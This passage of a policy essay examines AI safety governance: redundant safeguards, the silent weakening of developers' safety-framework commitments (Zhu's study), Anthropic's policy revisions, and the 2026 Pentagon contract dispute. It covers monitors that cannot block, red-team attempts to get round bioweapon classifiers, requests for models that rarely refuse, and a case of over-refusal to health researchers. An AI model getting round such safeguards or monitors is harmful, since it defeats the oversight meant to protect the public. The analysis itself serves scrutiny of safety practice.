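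Some of this overlap may only reflect that certain questions are hard for any system. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point about measurements of agreement between models, which depend on what the researcher counts as independence. The distinction matters for explaining the overlap, but less for deciding whether to drop a safeguard, because an attempt that gets past both layers does the same damage whether it was hard for any system to catch or exploited a shared flaw.

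In the process industry, which includes chemical plants and gas pipelines, engineers commonly estimate accident risk with layer of protection analysis. They give a safeguard no credit unless it is independent of the other safeguards and of the event that starts the accident. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* points out that this rule can be too pessimistic about safeguards that are only partly dependent. Primatech, a consultancy, adds that a safeguard must also be effective and auditable, and that it may qualify for one accident scenario but not another. By this standard, a promised control that doesn't exist yet would get no credit.

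Extra layers can also make people less careful. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could produce less security. One fault might defeat several layers at once, guards might leave the work to each other, and managers might take more risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses. Matthew Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's argument is a reason to plan carefully but doesn't show that extra guards are useless, which Sagan accepted. Even so, a developer that drops a refusal because it has monitoring is taking more risk because it feels protected,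 and the monitoring may leave users less safe than before.

### Risks that belong upstream

Some people think that certain risks should stay with the developer, however good the later controls are, because one release of a model reaches every user. Suppose 500 companies build products on the same model and each has a 99% chance of monitoring its users properly. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 500 monitor properly is less than 1%, and an attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't. A safeguard in the model protects all 500 products, including those whose owners have never thought about the risk.

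Wang accepts much of this argument. Developers see dangerous abilities earlier than their customers, can act before those abilities spread, and may prevent releases whose dangers customers could not detect in time. Goemans and colleagues add that when one model dominates, its subtle flaws appear everywhere. The timing condition is especially hard to meet when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

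In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and think developers should train models to refuse it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes many criticisms of model-centred governance as compelling, and proposes making deployers responsible for the risks of particular uses but not for systemic ones.

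A single release also spreads the developer's mistakes. An overly broad refusal stops vaccine researchers everywhere, and a danger the developer misses reaches every product built on the release. The reach of a release is therefore a reason to test upstream safeguards carefully, as well as to have them.

Later controls suit phishing fairly well, since the text is innocent without its context and email scanners can catch many of the attacks. Abuse images are clearly better handled by upstream refusals. Help with dangerous biology is a harder case, because most of the questions are innocent and refusing them obstructs real science, yet the worst outcome is an epidemic. The tested arrangement for checked laboratories described earlier would be defensible, but it would be much harder for a developer to defend relaxing its refusals for everyone and promising to watch for misuse.

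## Whether written commitments survive revision: developers' safety frameworks

Many of the promised controls in AI exist only as written commitments in a developer's safety framework. If a company later removes important commitments, it still has a framework on its website, but the public has less protection. Continuity is the easiest of the five conditions to test because most old versions are still available, and anyone can compare them with the new ones.

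### What developers do to their commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares nearly every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Five developers have never issued a second labelled version, so the results come from twelve revisions by the other seven. Zhu broke these documents into 710 commitment instances. Zhu counts any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice as a commitment, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". A plain description of what the company does counts as the strongest kind.

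Zhu then looked for each old commitment in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. "Relocated" means the commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. A commitment with no predecessor counts as an addition. Rewording counts as a change only if it is material, meaning it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

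Developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of those. By my count from Zhu's table, the earlier versions contained 536 commitments, so those 230 were about 43% of the total, and about as many survived intact. Developers also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so the frameworks are not simply shrinking.

Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it also became stronger in another respect. Without these mixed cases, the weakened share falls to 70%.

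Many of the losses are in the parts that an outsider could have checked. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as AI substantially speeding up AI development, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The next version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. xAI had said it would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half of the time on a test called MASK. It later replaced this lenient but checkable limit with a general judgement about whether each risk was acceptable.

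### What developers tell their readers

Zhu also checked whether each developer had told the public about its changes. A change is "announced" if someone reading only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta, for example, wrote in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." A change is "partially announced" if the developer names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, when it had lengthened the interval between reviews from six months to twelve. A change is "silent" if the developer mentions neither the commitment nor its group. In the 2025 revision that also dropped persuasion from its framework, OpenAI made its commitment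 to enable outside research and government access discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. For the other eight, Zhu gives two rates. The strict reading treats partial announcements as silent, and by that standard readers could not identify 64% of material changes. The lenient reading counts only the fully silent ones, which make up 30%. The remaining third are changes like Microsoft's, where the developer names the subject and leaves readers to find out what happened to it.

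| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | Changes not identified (strict, including additions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 47 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 56 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 32 | 30 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 17 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 6 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 11 | 67% |
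| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 13 | 9 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 15 | 11 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 66 | 43 | No account |

Long explanations of revisions aren't much more complete than short ones. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long but identifies only 28 of 86 material changes. OpenAI identified 18 of 42 in under 2,000 words. Across the eight revisions, developers that listed more separate items tended to omit fewer changes, but the sample is too small to show how strong that relationship is.

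On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings are silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Decoupling predicts this pattern, because an organisation that wants outside confidence will describe what it adds more clearly than what it loosens. But on the lenient reading the gap almost disappears (33% against 30%). Developers seem to mention weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but to be vaguer about the direction of the change when it is a weakening. Zhu infers no motive, and notes that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

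Relocations matter most for policy laundering, because a developer can defend them by saying that the protection still exists somewhere else. Only eight relocations can be checked against the developer's own account of its changes, and in six of them the account does not mention the move. That is suggestive, but eight cases are far too few to give a reliable rate. One of these six concerns security audits. Anthropic's old policy described independent validation, sample-based audits and testing by renowned outside experts. After version 3.0, the nearest equivalent was a passage in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which mentions regular testing and independent review in much more general terms. Anthropic did not disclose this move in its account. The company had also withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance document from the portal that hosts it, so readers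 cannot check its changelog against them.

These numbers need some caution because a Claude model did the first round of coding and language models performed every reliability check. No human coded the documents independently of Zhu, who wrote the codebook and settled the disputes. Two other Claude models agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material and in which direction it went. They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced it, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Rechecking the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%. I would put more weight on the finding that commitments mostly weaken than on any exact rate of silence. Claude was also coding the policies of its own developer, Anthropic, but the weakening share is still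 67% when Anthropic is excluded.

### Adaptation or weakening

A commitment that is weaker on paper may still be an improvement. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In its notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late and explains that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. This may well be true, but a company that found the testing a nuisance could give the same explanation, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the case.

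Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined this difficulty as part of a larger assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues concluded that observers cannot easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation without changelogs and reasons for the changes.

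A changelog would only partly solve the problem. To judge whether a new measure protects people as well as an old one, you need to know how much risk the developer was originally willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues recommend stating this as a probability and severity of harm, so that any later relaxation is visible. They found that every developer scored below 25% on this, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. A company with no stated limit can change its safeguards and truthfully say that it is still keeping risk acceptable.

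The scores measure what developers wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company can also have good safeguards that it never put into a framework. But when a control is promised for later, the written commitment matters a good deal, because it is what the public gets in exchange for giving up the earlier safeguard.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. In the May 2025 edition (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

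The promise had never been absolute, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Zhu found that the second version also replaced the general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and coded that change as silent. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. But a narrower promise to pause training until security was ready survived until 2026.

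Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to keep its existing protections, including classifiers and access controls, that guard against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Earlier versions presented protection against states stealing model weights as a future requirement, but the new version makes it a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

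#### The competition argument

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. If one company pauses and the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research and influence what happens next. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

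Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund, he thinks that sufficient regulation is unlikely and that the highest security standards are not currently possible. Another argument for the rewrite is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. Karnofsky also worries about the period when a developer can no longer show that its model is safe but can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. A pause then might look like a false alarm and make the next warning less credible.

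I find the competition argument fairly convincing when rivals are close behind and unlikely to stop. It is much weaker when one developer is well ahead, because a pause then gives everyone more time. Anthropic accepts this and retained a commitment to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of that lead, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence is clear.

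The argument also depends on Anthropic being a better company to have at the frontier than whoever would replace it. That may be true, but any developer can believe it about itself. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind can consider how much risk its models add relative to competitors' models when making deployment decisions. If each company's standard depends on the others, all of them can lower their standards and each can accurately cite the others as its reason. Stelling and colleagues warn about this kind of collective weakening.

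Competition doesn't explain every cut either. In Version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that needed investigation and might call for stronger safeguards. Keeping the list would hardly have weakened its competitive position, and Anthropic didn't mention the removal in its account of the revision. Williams and Freund suggest several other promises that a company could keep even if its competitors didn't make them, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

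#### What replaced the pause

Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and the company's reasons for going ahead. They cover publicly deployed models and internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself against these goals but says they are not hard commitments.

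Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is significantly redacted. The first condition is demanding, since the model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The second depends on the judgement of Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. They can publish their criticisms but cannot block a release.

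Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing mitigations. Zhu counted 60 changes to existing commitments in version 3.0, of which 56 were weakenings, removals or relocations. The two claims are compatible because Zhu counts written promises, many of which concern future models and can be weakened without changing current safeguards.

They were initially rather negative about the revision, mainly because they thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits high risk in a Risk Report but justifies deployment anyway, that won't cause the alarm that breaking a promise to pause would have. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and use the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to claim that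 its contribution to the risk was small. They prefer that the company state honestly what it will do. They also consider the new reports valuable, though these still rely largely on Anthropic assessing itself.

I think the removal of the pause mostly falls outside the definition of policy laundering. Anthropic said openly that it was giving up a unilateral promise and explained why it thought the promise was a mistake. It didn't claim that a Risk Report would stop a dangerous model. If it had, the claim would have failed the test of force. The danger is that somebody else will make that claim, for example by opposing a law on the grounds that frontier developers already have safety frameworks. A legislator who remembers the 2023 version may believe those frameworks still contain a promise to stop.

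### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic has delivered a good part of what it promised. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August, roughly keeping to the longest interval it had allowed itself. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which helps readers follow the revisions. An outside review by METR questioned the method of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

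The Roadmap has also produced results. By April Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. A harder goal required the company to find ways round its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic made that comparison itself, but the goal was specific and had a deadline, so outsiders at least know what to ask about.

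Meanwhile, the policy kept changing. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026:

- Version 3.1 (April) redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research and stated that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2 (April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
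- Version 3.3 (May) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 (July) revised the AI research threshold again and reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see full Risk Reports.

The change in version 3.2 strengthens the framework because someone other than management can now ask for a review. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications with no significant effect on substance, but Zhu traced all 61 commitments in that revision and found five material changes, four of which weakened the framework. Anthropic published a redline, or marked-up copy, that shows all five, but its prose summaries omit one and give only the subject of another.

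The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the AI research threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. This is a reasonable technical argument, but in version 3.0 the same measure of progress also determined which models counted as highly capable, and therefore when Anthropic had to seek an outside review or delay while in the lead. A company that can redefine the measure can postpone those duties without changing the text that sets them out.

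The July version also cut back a safeguard that had supported version 3.0's limited external review. In February, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff, and noted that employees could object if the public version hid too much. Since July, it has promised full copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest, citing the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. Many employees could still object, though management can choose who receives the full copies.

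#### A delay without a pledge

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would slow down to improve its safeguards. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was assigning more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying training and pausing release protect against different risks, because a company that holds back a release can still train the model and use it internally.

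Either way, a company without a firm pledge to pause chose to slow down, which supports Karnofsky's view that flexible policies can still lead to caution. It also shows that a company can slow down somewhat on its own despite competition. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted it anyway.

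But the old commitment was supposed to require a pause for as long as the safeguards were inadequate, which might have meant years for protection against states. A six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice. It was also voluntary, so Anthropic would have broken no promise by starting training in November as planned. Since version 3.1, the policy has said that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its specific commitments don't cover. This gives someone deciding whether to give up another safeguard some reason to trust the current management, but very little assurance about a future one.

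### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the European Union have both turned safety frameworks into documents with legal consequences. As Zhu describes the rules, California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and signatories must send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

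These duties make revisions harder to hide, but a developer can satisfy them with a summary as vague as Microsoft's, giving a good reason for making its procedures "more flexible" without listing the procedures. On the strict reading, 67% of changes were silent in the five revisions with accounts that Zhu dated after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, compared with 60% in the three before. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but there is no sign of improvement yet.

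California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The threat of fines encourages developers to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer of them. Anthropic now keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework for statutory purposes and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the duty to justify changes applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic can weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to justify the change to California. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, has complained that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on internal deployments.

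Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu argues that a redline would meet this requirement automatically. I'm less sure, because a redline marks every edit without showing which ones matter, and in the version Zhu traced it didn't show the direction of two of the five changes. A short table beside the redline would fix this, and would take little work for a company that already knows what it changed. Developers would sometimes dispute which changes are material, but regulators could settle that by comparing the versions themselves, and the AI Office already receives the documents it would need.

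Even a complete list would arrive after the developer had made the change. On these accounts, neither law requires a developer to keep an old commitment until it has shown that the new one protects people equally well. Anyone who gives up a statute or a trained refusal in return for a promise in a safety framework would need such a requirement, or a right to restore the original safeguard when the promise changes.

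## Who has the authority to refuse: military contracts for "all lawful" use

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and still sell a model on terms that let the customer do things the developer considers dangerous, so someone needs the authority to refuse those terms. Military sales are a hard test of that authority because the customer is part of the government that writes many of the rules. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted that AI companies let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic kept two restrictions, and the Department excluded it. OpenAI accepted the wording and said other controls would protect the same limits.

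### The dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contracts, drawing on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

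Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal, and the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

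Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later counted the inconsistency between these threats against the government, since they implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

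OpenAI reached its own agreement that same day, published the main clauses on 28 February and announced an amendment on 2 March. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, but the talks continued. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close here".

Google made an agreement with the Department in April, and other companies followed in May. By the end of August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). These agreements confirmed what Hegseth had told Anthropic in February, that he had many other vendors to choose from.

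### What it costs to refuse

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The first statute, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence in the Northern District of California showed that Anthropic could do neither, because a deployed Claude model doesn't change and Anthropic cannot access it. Nor can Anthropic see what the military asks it. The Department and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. On 27 August Lin set the designation aside and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

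The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Department can't use old versions forever. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference to the majority, which also found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it required deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

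These rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and Lin accepted that the Department could buy its AI from any supplier. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

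Anthropic had the authority to refuse in the sense that nobody made it sign, but it risked losing far more than one contract. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation during the case and called the financial risk to a single company "relatively contained", but a smaller supplier might not survive such losses.

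Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading seems to have no clear limit, since any developer that trains a model to decline a lawful military task is shaping what the product will do. The government can answer that it has no reason to use this power against a supplier that has accepted its essential terms, but a supplier's authority to refuse would then depend on what the Secretary considers essential.

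Even asking how the military used Claude was risky for Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the Department that he did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. Because Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, such questions were one of the few ways it could learn whether its customer was keeping to the contract.

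### Reading OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. In July, OpenAI described these red lines as "contractual restrictions". They are stated without conditions, but the contract language OpenAI published includes conditions.

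The first clause permits use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The published wording does not specify who decides whether a purpose is lawful. In practice, the Department's lawyers will decide first, and a court will rule only if someone affected finds out and can sue, which is unlikely when the use is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) calls lawfulness a floor that leaves open whether civil-liberties protections and technical standards are adequate.

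The weapons clause bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause prohibits nothing. "Independently" narrows it further, because a model that picks targets for an officer to approve isn't directing weapons independently. The clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already require human approval. Since the Department writes its own policy, it could reduce its obligations to OpenAI by revising that policy without OpenAI's involvement.

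OpenAI says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen the limits. The published clauses support this only in part. One clause cites the 25 January 2023 version of directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, but that sentence requires testing before deployment. The separate sentence about human control refers to law and policy without any date. The surveillance clauses cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and other laws by name, but citing a law's name and year doesn't normally exclude later amendments. "Applicable" law usually means whatever law applies at the time. An unpublished clause may tie all of these references to today's versions, but OpenAI would need to publish it before outsiders could rely on the claim.

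The original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which arguably allowed any monitoring that had some constraint. The amendment of 2 March is much better because it prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of US persons, including with personal data the government has bought from commercial sellers. Such purchases are a well-known way for agencies to get information without a warrant.

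The amended ban applies only when someone "intentionally" uses the system for domestic surveillance. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it returns detailed profiles of forty Americans, the analyst may not have intended that, in which case the ban would not apply. Anthropic raised this problem in its negotiations, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Suppliers also have difficulty establishing intention, because they see the request but not the reason for it.

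The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, which OpenAI could refuse to sign. However, this assurance appears in OpenAI's summary of the amendment, not in the contract language the company quoted.

| Term | Who can enforce it | Information needed | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
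| All lawful purposes | The Department's lawyers, then possibly a court | Mostly classified records | New laws, orders or legal interpretations |
| Limit on autonomous weapons | The Department, or OpenAI by objecting or terminating | Which weapon the model's output reaches, and which rules apply to it | A revised Department policy, unless the contract freezes the old one |
| Limit on domestic surveillance | The Department, or OpenAI by objecting or terminating | The target's nationality and the user's intention | An amendment, or a narrow reading of "intentionally" |
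| Cloud-only deployment | OpenAI, by keeping the model on cloud servers | Only its own deployment records | A new agreement |
| Discretion over the safety stack | OpenAI, by blocking requests | The requests and answers its classifiers examine | Pressure from the Department, or an amendment |
| Cleared staff | Nobody, on the published terms | Whatever the Department lets them see | Loss of clearance or access |
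| Termination | OpenAI | Evidence of a breach | Fear of designation, or an order to keep supplying |
| Law and policy as of today | OpenAI, in a dispute with the Department | The full contract | An amendment by both parties |

The cloud-only term is the most dependable control because OpenAI doesn't have to detect or prove anything. Without a copy of the model, the Department can't run it on board a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a copy. This is convincing for a weapon that has to work when an enemy jams its communications, but less so for one that can receive instructions over a network. Keeping a model in the cloud also does nothing to prevent surveillance, because the data and the analysts are usually on a network. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it cites cloud deployment when explaining why its models can't power autonomous weapons but not in its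 matching answer on surveillance.

OpenAI's strongest power may be its discretion over its safety stack. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers and check independently that nobody crosses the red lines, but the contract language it published doesn't mention this discretion. If a classifier blocked something the Department thought lawful, the Department could cite the clause permitting all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its control of the stack. Nobody outside can tell which of them would prevail under the full contract.

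The Department has also shown an interest in fewer refusals. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports on a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, and that it rejected the language and the Department agreed to remove it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. It remains unclear what OpenAI signed, but by OpenAI's own account the Department had asked for fewer refusals.

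The remaining controls depend heavily on the Department's cooperation. OpenAI says cleared engineers will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but it doesn't say that any of them may stop an operation. The government grants their clearances and can revoke them. An employee who saw something alarming might also be unable to describe it to most of the people at OpenAI who would have to decide how to respond.

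OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Department breaks the terms. That would end future use but wouldn't undo a strike or delete a database, and the Department could turn to Gemini or Grok. OpenAI would also have to consider whether leaving might get it designated, as Anthropic was. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests the government might not let a valued supplier leave.

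### OpenAI's criticism of other laboratories

OpenAI justified its approach partly by criticising its competitors. It said other laboratories had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It didn't name those laboratories, though elsewhere in the same post it claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one.

The evidence from the Northern District of California partly supports this criticism of Anthropic. The commercial version of Claude is protected by its training, by safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and by a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court found that the military usage policy was "purely contractual". Anthropic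 therefore had a written ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare but no technical means of detecting a breach after deployment.

Anthropic had not removed its guardrails altogether, because training still influenced what Claude would do. The D.C. Circuit relied on this when it upheld the designation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. A company can also have good reasons to loosen safeguards for a government customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this.

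Amodei's reply leaked. The court order describes an article in The Information that claimed to publish a memo he sent employees on 27 February. In it he called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Department had supposedly agreed on "safety theater", and accused them of lying about it. Amodei was writing about a rival hours after losing his own position, so his judgement warrants some caution. OpenAI had an equally obvious interest in presenting its deal as the safer one. Outsiders can't settle the argument by testing either system, because both deployments are classified.

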